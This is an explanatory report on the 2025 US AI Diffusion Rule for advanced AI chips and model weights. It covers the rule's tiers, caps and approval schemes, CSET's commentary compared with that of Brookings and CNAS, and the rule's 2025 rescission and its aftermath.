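# Georgetown CSET on the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

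## What the January 2025 rule required

Georgetown University founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization, within its Walsh School of Foreign Service in January 2019. CSET gives policymakers data-driven analysis of the security implications of emerging technologies. Its Emerging Technology Observatory maintains AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies.

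The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation on the export of advanced AI chips and the most powerful AI models. The Biden administration issued it in its last week in office, but companies never had to comply with it because the Trump administration announced its rescission in May 2025. The full text is *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. CSET's archive holds most of the operative text as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which the editors labeled as especially important or interesting.

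### Why the United States controls AI chips

Developers train an advanced AI model by running a very large amount of data through it and adjusting its numerical parameters, or weights, to improve its outputs. Training takes thousands of specialized chips and several months. A model's design and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, so BIS treated access to large clusters of chips as the point where export controls could be effective.

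The bureau justified controlling them by pointing to what a hostile government or group might do with the resulting models. US intelligence agencies had assessed that AI could support offensive cyber operations, assist mass surveillance and help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction. BIS had also concluded that foreign militaries would use AI to plan and decide faster and to improve autonomous weapons.

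In October 2022 BIS introduced the first controls, which required a licence to export certain advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China. It also restricted the equipment for making such chips. In October 2023 BIS revised the technical thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more countries of concern. It also required a licence to supply these chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, so that such companies could not avoid the requirement by buying through overseas offices. In late 2024 BIS added a scheme for approving trusted data centres in advance and new controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.

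These earlier controls addressed the risk of even small numbers of chips reaching particular adversaries. Buyers in much of the rest of the world could still import any quantity without a licence. BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. This is one form of diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a forbidden country or user. The 2025 rule therefore addressed the export to any country of enough chips to train a leading model.

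### A licence requirement for the whole world

Under the rule's worldwide licence requirement, an exporter needed BIS's authorization to send an advanced AI chip to any destination, including allies. The rest of the rule consisted of exemptions, approvals and limits.

Whether a chip counted as advanced depended mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export controls. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Multiplying by bit length puts chips on a common scale, because a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The requirement covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covered chips with a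 TPP of 1,600 or more if they had enough computing power for their area of silicon, so that a buyer could not simply assemble a cluster from smaller chips of the same quality.

Nvidia has its leading chips manufactured in Taiwan, so a control on goods leaving American ports would have missed many of them. BIS relied on a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The 2023 version applied to chips bound for listed countries, and the new rule replaced that list with the word "worldwide".

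The rule had two exemptions for ordinary commerce. The first let companies export chips without a licence to any country not under an arms embargo, if the chips were not designed or marketed for data centres. The second let private companies ship controlled chips to one another for development, production and storage, provided that they counted the chips entering and leaving each facility and that the final customers were outside the embargoed countries.

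### The three tiers

The rule treated any other shipment according to where the chips were going and where the buyer had its headquarters. Its text does not use the word "tier", but the country groups soon became known as tiers.

Tier 1 consisted of 18 close allies and partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Spain and Italy. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The same list includes the United States. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Buyers there could import any number of chips without a licence if they first certified that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing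 power to train a model covered by the rule's separate control on AI models. They had to send the certificate to BIS only when their orders reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The exemption also depended on where a buyer had its headquarters and parent, so a company with either in India could not use it for a data centre in Germany.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Under the rule, BIS continued to presume denial of their applications, whatever the quantity, and the same presumption applied to companies from these countries operating abroad.

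Every other country fell into Tier 2, including partners as different as India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland. Nearly all of the rule's new provisions concerned this group.

### Small orders and the country cap

The rule let each Tier 2 buyer obtain up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. BIS judged this to be well below what anyone would need to train a leading model. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company and covered purchases from all suppliers together, so a buyer could not get around it by ordering through several subsidiaries or sellers. The exporter had to ship directly to the owner rather than through a distributor, and obtain a certificate that the owner was still under the limit. Exporters also had to notify BIS before making exempt shipments of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more.

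Above that level, the exporter applied for a licence, and the application counted toward a country cap. Each Tier 2 country's cap was a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval until the licensed total reached the cap, after which its policy was to deny applications. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke down, went missing or left the country through resale were subtracted from the total. To stop applicants from reserving capacity they did not intend to use, BIS required a purchase order or equivalent contract with each application and generally issued licences for one year instead of the usual four.

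The cap of 790 million TPP equals 50,000 H100s per country over three years, at 15,800 TPP per chip. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. A country buying only B200s would have reached its cap at about 22,000 chips. Because the cap was fixed in TPP through 2027, each new generation of chips would have lowered the number a country could import without changing the total computing power it could install.

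A government could have its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. The rule's list of countries that had done so was empty on publication. BIS planned to review the allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. It set none for years after 2027.

### Validated end users

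Companies planning data centres larger than the country cap allowed could seek approval as validated end users. BIS approves these companies in advance to receive controlled chips at their data centres without a licence for each shipment. The rule split the October 2024 validated end user scheme into a universal and a national approval.

The universal approval was open to companies with headquarters in the United States or another Tier 1 country. One approval let the company build in any country outside Tier 3, though it had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. In return the company accepted limits on where it placed its computing power, measured as a share of everything that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

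- It could place no more than 25 percent outside Tier 1.
- It could place no more than 7 percent in any single country outside Tier 1.
- A company based in the United States also had to keep at least half at home.

An American cloud provider with computing power equal to a million H100s could have installed the equivalent of 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them. At least 500,000 would have had to stay in the United States. The limits were percentages of the provider's total computing power, so it could expand in Tier 2 as long as it also expanded at home and in allied countries.

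A national approval covered one country, so a company that wanted to build in several needed one for each. Companies from anywhere outside Tier 3 could apply, which made national approval the main route for large buyers from Tier 2. Applicants had to provide more information than they would for a universal approval. They had to list their current and potential customers, unless there was a legal obstacle, and show how they could verify that their chips had stayed in the approved country. One method suggested in the rule was to measure how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby. For companies outside Tier 1, approval also depended on an arrangement between their government and the United States.

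National approvals came with a ceiling for each company in each country, and the ceiling rose over time. The table gives the rule's figures with approximate equivalents in the two Nvidia chips.

| Period | Ceiling per company per country (TPP) | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 18,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 | 26,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 | 35,000 |
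| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 | 53,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 | 75,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 | 97,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | 119,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 141,000 |

Each figure is the total a company could have installed by then, including what it already had under the approval. BIS estimated how large a cluster developers would need for the most advanced models and set the ceilings about twelve months, or one generation, behind that. The ceilings convert to almost exactly round numbers of H100s, which suggests that officials had that chip in mind.

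These chips did not count toward the host country's cap, and several approved companies could operate in one country, each with its own ceiling. Small orders did not count toward the cap either, according to the press release that accompanied the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The 790 million TPP cap therefore limited ordinary licences, and a Tier 2 country's total imports could be well above it if enough companies won approval.

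Both kinds of validated end user had to meet a long list of security conditions, which AGORA's copy of the rule includes in full. Many of them concerned ties to Tier 3 countries. The company could have no links to those countries' military or intelligence services, including joint research, and it had to end any dependence on Chinese or other Tier 3 suppliers for advanced chips and certain networking equipment. It also had to report investments from those countries above a low threshold.

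Other conditions governed the data centre itself. The operator had to meet the cybersecurity standard that US agencies require of cloud services handling their most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a response time of 15 minutes. Staff with unescorted access had to pass vetting, and anyone who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service was excluded. Chips needed a documented chain of custody in transit, and the company had to report to BIS twice a year on its chips at each facility.

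The rule also limited how validated end users could use their chips. Without further authorization, a validated end user could not train a model outside Tier 1 if the model exceeded the rule's threshold for controlled models, or rent out its chips for that purpose to a company from outside Tier 1. It could still run finished models for customers and do modest further training of an existing model. BIS could revoke the approval of a company that broke the conditions.

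### The control on model weights

The rule introduced the first licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. This was to address the risk that a government unable to buy enough chips to train an advanced model might steal or acquire the weights of a finished one, which can be copied and sent across the world instantly.

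BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's abilities. In the rule's example of a simple network, training takes six operations per parameter for each item of data. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion items. BIS did not restrict models below the threshold because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones.

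BIS would presumptively deny licences to export model weights to recipients based outside Tier 1. Companies based in Tier 1 needed no licence and could store weights at any facility outside Tier 3 that met the main security conditions for validated end users. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law, through another foreign direct product rule.

The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted the weights of any closed model less capable than the best published one, since a thief would gain nothing from them. The effective threshold would therefore rise as open models improved. The rule placed no new restriction on using a controlled model over the internet, so a customer in a Tier 2 country could send it questions and receive answers without holding the weights.

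### The timetable

BIS issued the regulation as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a rule into effect before taking public comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and public comments were due the same day. The most demanding security conditions, on data centre protection, cybersecurity and staff vetting, had a deadline of 15 January 2026. Chip exports, however, were to count against the country caps from the day the rule took effect.

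## CSET's view of the tiers, caps and approvals before May 2025

While the rule was pending, CSET expressed its views in brief remarks by staff, two issues of its newsletter and a set of general AI policy recommendations to the Trump administration. It published no long study of the rule during that time.

Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET analyst who studies AI chip supply chains and export controls, gave the most direct assessment in GZERO Media (2025) on 14 January 2025, the day after the rule took effect. He said the rule was "not just about China" but might make Chinese chip smuggling more difficult. He thought it could hurt American businesses, including chip companies and cloud providers, and, perhaps more importantly, damage relations with allies that had not received preferential treatment. Feldgoise did not name these allies, but GZERO Media gave Mexico, Switzerland and Israel as examples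 of strategic partners in Tier 2. He did not say whether the gain against smuggling outweighed these harms. He noted that companies had until 15 May to comply, which left the incoming administration time to revise the rule.

Feldgoise's point about smuggling is plausible because, under the rule, front companies in much of the world could no longer have bought unlimited numbers of chips and passed them on to China.

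Small orders remained a weak point in the rule. CSET's newsletter, policy.ai, reported in February an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had access to at least 20,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, half of them H100s. The United States had never allowed H100 exports to China, so CSET reasoned that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Six Tier 2 buyers, each using its full licence-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s, could have obtained 10,000 in a year. Front companies with no visible links to one another would each have had their own allowance.

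### What CSET told its newsletter readers

CSET described the rule's three tiers in the January issue of policy.ai without judging them, and said in a separate item that the new controls made it harder to build AI data centres outside the United States. It took no position on which countries belonged in Tier 1. Feldgoise was concerned that BIS had excluded allies from that tier, but CSET did not repeat this criticism in the newsletter.

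CSET mistakenly wrote in its newsletter that a Tier 2 country could import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips "annually" as a baseline. The cap was a three-year total, as The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reported, so the error made it seem three times as generous as it was. GZERO Media also described the cap as a yearly limit. CSET did not say whether it considered the figure too high or too low.

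CSET presented validated end users, which it called "Verified End Users", as one of several ways for a country to increase its cap. That understated their importance, because these users' chips did not count toward the cap, and by 2027 a single company with a national approval could have installed more than six times the basic cap. CSET gave no opinion on the security conditions for approval or on the 25 and 7 percent limits for universal validated end users. Feldgoise had said that cloud providers could suffer, but not which provision would hurt them.

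By the February issue, President Trump had ordered a review of export controls, but CSET wrote that he did not seem intent on departing dramatically from Biden's approach. It reported that, after DeepSeek's success, Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren had written to the commerce secretary urging him to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule and clamp down on chip smuggling. CSET took no position on their request. CSET's forecast of Trump's approach was wrong about the rule, which the administration moved to rescind in May, but more accurate on China, where the administration imposed a new licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip. CSET's director of strategy, Helen Toner, commented on that requirement in Foreign Policy.

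### Helen Toner on keeping the existing controls

Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had defended the existing controls on chips for China in late January. DeepSeek had just released a low-cost model that outperformed OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and some observers took this as evidence the controls had failed. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*, reported Toner's view that revoking the controls would be a "huge victory" for China. She regarded DeepSeek as a "fast follower" and said China's access to computing power remained quite restricted.

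Toner was less sure that the controls had been a good idea. She had "mixed feelings" about them and called their wisdom an open question. But in her view they had already alerted China that chips were a strategic technology, and had given companies around the world a reason to avoid American components so that US export law would not apply to them. Since that harm was already done, she argued, Washington should concentrate on making the controls work.

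This argument is weaker for the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule's costs had yet to be incurred in January 2025, since no company had yet had to comply and buyers in Tier 2 had only just learned that they would face limits. One could accept Toner's case for keeping the controls on China and still oppose a licence requirement for the rest of the world. Toner told Fortune that Trump might weaken the measures Biden had announced in his last week in office, but the only one she discussed in any detail was a separate update meant to stop China's Huawei from using shell companies to have its chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. She offered no view on the tiers, caps or approvals.

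CSET staff also testified in Washington during these months at hearings on other subjects. On 6 February, research analyst Hanna Dohmen appeared at *Made in China 2025* (2025), a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing on China's progress in technology. On 7 May, CSET's Toner spoke to a House subcommittee about trade secrets and AI.

BIS accepted public comments on the rule throughout this period. Feldgoise's staff page at CSET lists three responses to earlier Commerce Department proposals and requests for information, but none to the AI Diffusion Rule.

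### The March 2025 submission

In January 2025 Trump directed officials to draft an AI Action Plan, and the government asked the public for suggestions. CSET sent its recommendations in March. They are the best evidence of CSET's institutional position on export controls, because the whole staff contributed to them. Feldgoise is among those thanked by name.

In its English summary, CSET recommended that the United States lead its allies in coordinating export controls and "rigorously evaluate" the results. The details are in a Chinese machine translation of the full submission, CSET's *RFI响应* ("RFI response"). The translation is rough, at one point rendering BIS as the Bank for International Settlements, but the export control recommendations are clear enough. None of them mentions the AI Diffusion Rule.

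CSET supported export controls as a way to delay China's progress in chips and AI and make it more expensive. It wanted BIS to carry out a scenario-planning assessment before introducing any new control. In that assessment, BIS would:

- state the goals of the policy and test the assumptions behind it;
- estimate the economic effects on American and allied companies;
- consider how China might retaliate or adapt;
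- look at long-term consequences as well as immediate ones.

Once a control was in force, BIS would regularly review progress toward its stated goals, any side effects, and developments in Chinese chipmaking and AI. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a survey of the public's suggestions, listed scenario planning and closer monitoring of export controls among them.

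CSET also urged BIS to develop joint strategies with allies and to explain to them why the controls served shared interests. It warned against overusing the foreign direct product rule to control goods made abroad. Frequent use could lead foreign companies to design products without American technology and components, which would undermine cooperation with allies and, in the long run, the US strategy itself.

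CSET did not apply these recommendations to the AI Diffusion Rule, but they can be used to judge it. The Diffusion Rule conflicts with them most clearly in its use of the foreign direct product rule, which BIS used in January 2025 to control advanced chips worldwide and AI models trained abroad. This would have given a data centre operator in India or Brazil that had never dealt with US export law a reason to look for suppliers not subject to it.

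The order of events also differed from the one CSET recommended. Officials may have done their own analysis beforehand, but companies and foreign governments could comment only once the rule was in force. They did have four months before the main compliance date.

CSET's account of DeepSeek shows why testing assumptions mattered. BIS had assumed that the yearly allowance of about 1,700 H100s was too small to train a leading model. According to the February newsletter, DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which performed at about the level of GPT-4, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A Tier 2 buyer could therefore have imported most of an equivalent cluster in one year without a licence, and the rest in the next.

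CSET pointed out limits to this comparison when it discussed DeepSeek's costs. The final training run cost an estimated $5.6 million, but DeepSeek had probably spent closer to $1 billion on stockpiled chips and earlier research, so a newcomer with 2,048 chips could not simply have repeated its work. Still, the gap between the allowance and a capable training cluster was smaller than BIS's reasoning implied.

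The rule's annual review of country allocations provided some of the evaluation that CSET wanted. But the review was narrower than CSET's proposal, because officials could adjust each country's share without assessing whether the caps were slowing China down.

CSET also said in the submission that it wanted more countries to adopt American AI, especially open models. It argued that adoption would build reliance on US technology, strengthen partnerships and limit the influence of Chinese models in developing countries. It also expected foreign users of open models to buy American services such as cloud computing. The rule fitted the aim of spreading open models, because BIS exempted published weights from control. It fitted the aim of selling cloud services less well, because it would have limited the data centres American providers could build in the countries where CSET hoped to see more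 customers.

### How CSET's statements compare with Brookings and CNAS

Other policy organizations took clearer positions. Brookings argued in a commentary, *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (23 January 2025), that the Trump administration should shelve the rule and start again. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank, offered a qualified defence in its comments on the rule, *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (29 April 2025).

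Brookings objected that the rule would create an artificial scarcity of chips in about 150 countries. It focused on the 7 and 25 percent limits for universal validated end users. A company trying to make the most of these limits would probably place 7 percent in each of three large markets, such as India and Brazil, leaving 4 percent for everyone else. Brookings concluded that if only a handful of American companies won approval, most Tier 2 countries would be largely unable to get significant quantities of advanced chips.

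That conclusion is too strong. The percentages limited where a cloud company could install its own chips, but did not restrict Nvidia's sales to other customers. Brookings mentioned national approvals but left out the country cap and the licence-free allowance. Any Tier 2 country could have imported the equivalent of 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences, plus whatever its smaller buyers ordered without one. The argument is more convincing as a prediction that American cloud companies would concentrate on a few large markets. Feldgoise's remark that the rule could hurt cloud providers is consistent with that prediction, but CSET did not discuss scarcity.

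Brookings also expected the approved companies to become a "cartel" that would build close relationships with regulators and lobby to preserve its privileged access, while newer companies struggled to get in. CSET raised a similar concern about the domestic market, but did not extend it to export approvals. In its March submission, it described an American AI industry dominated by a few companies with the power and motive to obstruct competitors, and called for rules to stop cloud providers from favouring large AI developers over small ones.

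Of Brookings' arguments, CSET's statements most strongly support the one about alternative suppliers. Brookings predicted that countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would invest in supply chains outside US jurisdiction, and that some would form closer technology ties with China. Toner had already described this incentive to build alternatives as a drawback of the earlier controls, and CSET repeated the warning in March.

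The loss of customers that Brookings feared was more of a long-term risk. Toner told Fortune that without TSMC, Huawei had to rely on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which was about two generations behind the leading edge. If the most obvious alternative to Nvidia was that far behind, Tier 2 buyers would have had few good substitutes before the caps ran out at the end of 2027. CNAS made a related point when it called computing power America's "most defensible advantage". The risk of losing customers would have grown if BIS had renewed the caps.

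CNAS endorsed the rule's national security aims and thought the rule could help preserve the US lead despite its risks. It suggested keeping "cap-like restrictions" on countries able to overtake the United States in AI, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and wanted small orders to remain easy everywhere. If BIS had limited the caps to such countries, partners such as Switzerland would have had less to complain about, easing Feldgoise's main concern. CSET did not propose different limits for different Tier 2 countries.

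CNAS and CSET had similar views on smuggling and diplomacy. CNAS said that smugglers were supplying China with advanced chips and that the government needed better enforcement. Feldgoise thought the rule might help with this. CNAS also acknowledged that the rule's complexity and broad use of export controls had caused substantial concern among international partners, much as Feldgoise had predicted in January. It added that policymakers should not design controls that the government lacks the capacity to enforce. The regular reviews CSET requested would have helped reveal such a problem, but in March CSET did not discuss whether BIS had enough staff or money to run the caps and approvals.

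CNAS was also concerned that a Chinese company could rent chips in an American or allied data centre and train a model over the internet. It recommended keeping the provisions that addressed this risk, or else requiring cloud companies to check the identity of customers who used very large amounts of computing power. CSET had published papers with CNAS in 2023 on how the government could cut off Chinese cloud access to controlled chips, but it did not say whether the rule's provisions were a good solution.

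Brookings and CNAS disagreed most sharply about what should happen while the new administration decided what to do. Brookings wanted it to start over, while CNAS warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to a rush of stockpiling and smuggling. Toner's advice against rolling back the existing controls is closer to the CNAS view, but it concerned chips for China. CSET did not say whether BIS should keep, revise or withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule.

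## The May 2025 rescission and CSET's account of its consequences

The Commerce Department announced the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

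Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalize the rescission and issue a replacement later.

### Eighteen months on the books

The rule had been in effect since January, and it stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations after the compliance date passed because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. An exporter who sent 10,000 H100s to India that summer without a licence would have been breaking a published rule and relying on Kessler's instruction for protection.

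Some advisers thought this was too risky. Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official, told a BIS advisory committee in June that she would advise companies to comply with the rules as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* (2025). Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said some companies were confused because they had heard they could still use the new licence exemptions in a rule that BIS planned to rescind.

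In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. Agencies must submit new rules to Congress before the rules take effect. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May 2026. It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but that the blanket refusal to enforce was a rule and Commerce had to submit it. The AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, partly because export control violations have a five-year statute of limitations.

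BIS published the formal rescission only on 19 November 2026, as part of a regulation that Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) lists as "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It had sent a rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It kept the exemption for companies that develop and manufacture chips. It also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, even though CSET had warned in March 2025 against overusing such provisions.

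### What CSET reported and what it inferred

CSET covered the announcement in one paragraph of its 15 May 2025 newsletter. It described the tiers, quoted BIS's two reasons and mentioned opposition from companies such as Nvidia and Oracle, but did not say whether rescinding the rule was a good idea. CSET correctly wrote that Commerce had "announced plans to rescind" the rule, but later in the paragraph it treated the rescission as complete.

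CSET's main judgement, based on timing, was that the diplomatic concerns "seem to have played an important role in the reversal". On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that the administration was negotiating agreements to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import large numbers of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. President Trump was visiting Riyadh at the time, and Saudi-backed companies announced partnerships with American firms including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google.

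The size of the Gulf deals makes the connection more convincing. Matthew Eitel, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reported that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had agreed to acquire "several hundred thousand" chips. In the UAE, the state-backed AI company G42 would lead a group of American firms in building a data centre campus. Its planned five gigawatts could power about 2.5 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, the company's newest generation at the time.

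The AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed each country about 22,000 Blackwell B200s through 2027. American cloud companies with universal approval could have exceeded that cap, but none could have put more than 7 percent of its computing power in the UAE. To fill the campus within that limit, they would have needed the equivalent of about 36 million Blackwell chips worldwide. The administration could hardly have supported a project of this size while keeping the rule as written.

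CSET's explanation fits the wording of BIS's diplomatic reason less well. BIS objected to "downgrading" countries, which describes what happened to Switzerland, Poland and India, whose buyers had not needed a licence before. Exports to Saudi Arabia and the UAE had required licences since 2023, so for them the main obstacle was the limit on quantity. The deals also promised large sales to some of the companies that wanted the rule gone, so the timing of the rescission alone cannot distinguish a diplomatic motive from a commercial one.

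### Which buyers still needed a licence

CSET said that the United States would still control chip exports to more than 40 countries under earlier Biden-era rules. These countries were those under arms embargoes and others to which BIS had extended the licence requirement in 2023, including the Gulf states and much of Central Asia.

The rescission therefore affected India and the UAE differently. The table shows whether an exporter needed a licence to send 10,000 H100s to a local company with no Chinese parent or customers.

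| Period | Buyer in India | Buyer in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | No | Yes |
| AI Diffusion Rule as written | Yes, within India's cap | Yes, within the UAE's cap |
| BIS's stated approach from May 2025 | No | Yes |
| From 19 November 2026 | No | Yes |

India gained the most from the rescission. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published the week before the announcement, had predicted that India would reach its cap quickly. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, Indian companies could order any number of chips, and American cloud providers could place any share of their computing power in India.

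The rescission removed the cap on what BIS could approve for an Emirati buyer but kept the licence requirement. It also ended the rule's presumption that BIS would approve orders within the cap. Access to chips now depended more on officials' judgement and on relations between the US and Emirati governments.

CSET correctly described what BIS intended to enforce, but Woolf said in June that some members of the Semiconductor Industry Association did not know whether the October 2022 and 2023 rules still legally applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced those rules' country-based requirements with a worldwide one, and BIS did not formally restore the country-based requirements until November 2026.

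Similar uncertainty arose over the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to these subsidiaries, wherever they were. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

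### The three guidance documents

BIS published three guidance documents with the May 2025 announcement, and CSET summarized them in one sentence.

In the first, BIS said that advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, had probably been developed in violation of US export controls, and that a company might commit a violation by taking "any action with respect to" them. The warning relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids almost any dealing with an item involved in an export violation. CSET wrote that using the chips "likely violates" US controls, which was slightly stronger than BIS's warning to users. Woolf said that companies could not tell how far the warning extended, because many had no way of knowing whether their business involved such chips.

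The second document, on diversion, listed warning signs that a customer might be planning to break the rules and described checks that sellers could make. The law firm Sheppard Mullin pointed out in National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* that the AI Diffusion Rule had made cloud providers responsible for some of the checks, whereas BIS now expected chip sellers to investigate cloud providers when they saw warning signs.

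CSET accurately described the third document as a restatement of existing "catch-all" controls, which restrict exports of any item, and some services, for certain uses and users. But CSET did not explain why the document was important. BIS said the document was meant to warn about the consequences of letting US chips train or run Chinese AI models. Without the AI Diffusion Rule, these general controls were one of the few tools BIS had against Chinese companies that used American chips outside China.

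### Individual deals and the missing replacement

CSET noted that BIS had given no date for the replacement rule but did not discuss what might go wrong in the meantime. The Carnegie article considered four options: a revised system of tiers, an American monopoly on advanced AI, repeal without a replacement, and bargaining with one country at a time.

The article favoured revising the tiers so that Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole European Union would join the most favoured group, India would have a higher limit, and cloud companies would no longer face the 7 percent limit. It also proposed cutting the licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s to about 300 at first, to limit what smugglers could collect through shell companies.

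The article's main objection to bargaining was that the government did not have enough staff for it. Officials would have to negotiate dozens of agreements and decide thousands of licence applications. The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy can each vote to deny an application or attach conditions. The Biden administration had spent months helping broker one deal between Microsoft and G42, and never reached a broader agreement with the UAE. The article predicted that bargaining would lead either to lopsided deals or to a backlog that stopped exports by accident.

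The predicted backlog depended on the United States requiring licences for every country to gain leverage. The Trump administration did not do this, so a buyer in India did not need a deal. The objection applies better to the Gulf, where large shipments still required licences. In the same newsletter, CSET reported that the White House wanted to give BIS another $122 million, an increase of more than 50 percent, but did not relate this to the Gulf deals. Eitel described the agency responsible for enforcing the deals' security terms as understaffed and underfunded.

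The administration argued that wider sales would protect American interests. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the Gulf deals would establish American technology as the global standard before competitors caught up. He also said that the UAE would pay for AI infrastructure in the United States at least as large as its own, and that American cloud companies would own and operate most of the computing power on the Emirati campus.

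This case partly resembles CSET's March submission, which favoured spreading American AI abroad to build reliance on US technology. The Carnegie article did not oppose sales to the Gulf either, but it argued that Washington should negotiate hard and make the Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. Eitel noted that details of the security conditions were sparse, which made it difficult to tell whether the administration had obtained enough in return. CSET gave no opinion on the terms.

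The Carnegie article also warned that controls on individual countries would push smuggling elsewhere. It expected the administration to restrict exports to Malaysia and Thailand, and said smugglers might then move to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. In November 2026 BIS introduced licence requirements for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. It said these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported. The requirements show that officials had come to see a risk of diversion well beyond the two countries expected in May 2025, but because BIS restricted all five at once, this does not prove that controls on one country had driven smugglers to another.

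### Chinese companies and rented chips

American ownership of a data centre may make its chips harder to smuggle, but it does not by itself stop Chinese companies from renting them over the internet. CNAS had raised this risk in its comments on the rule. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

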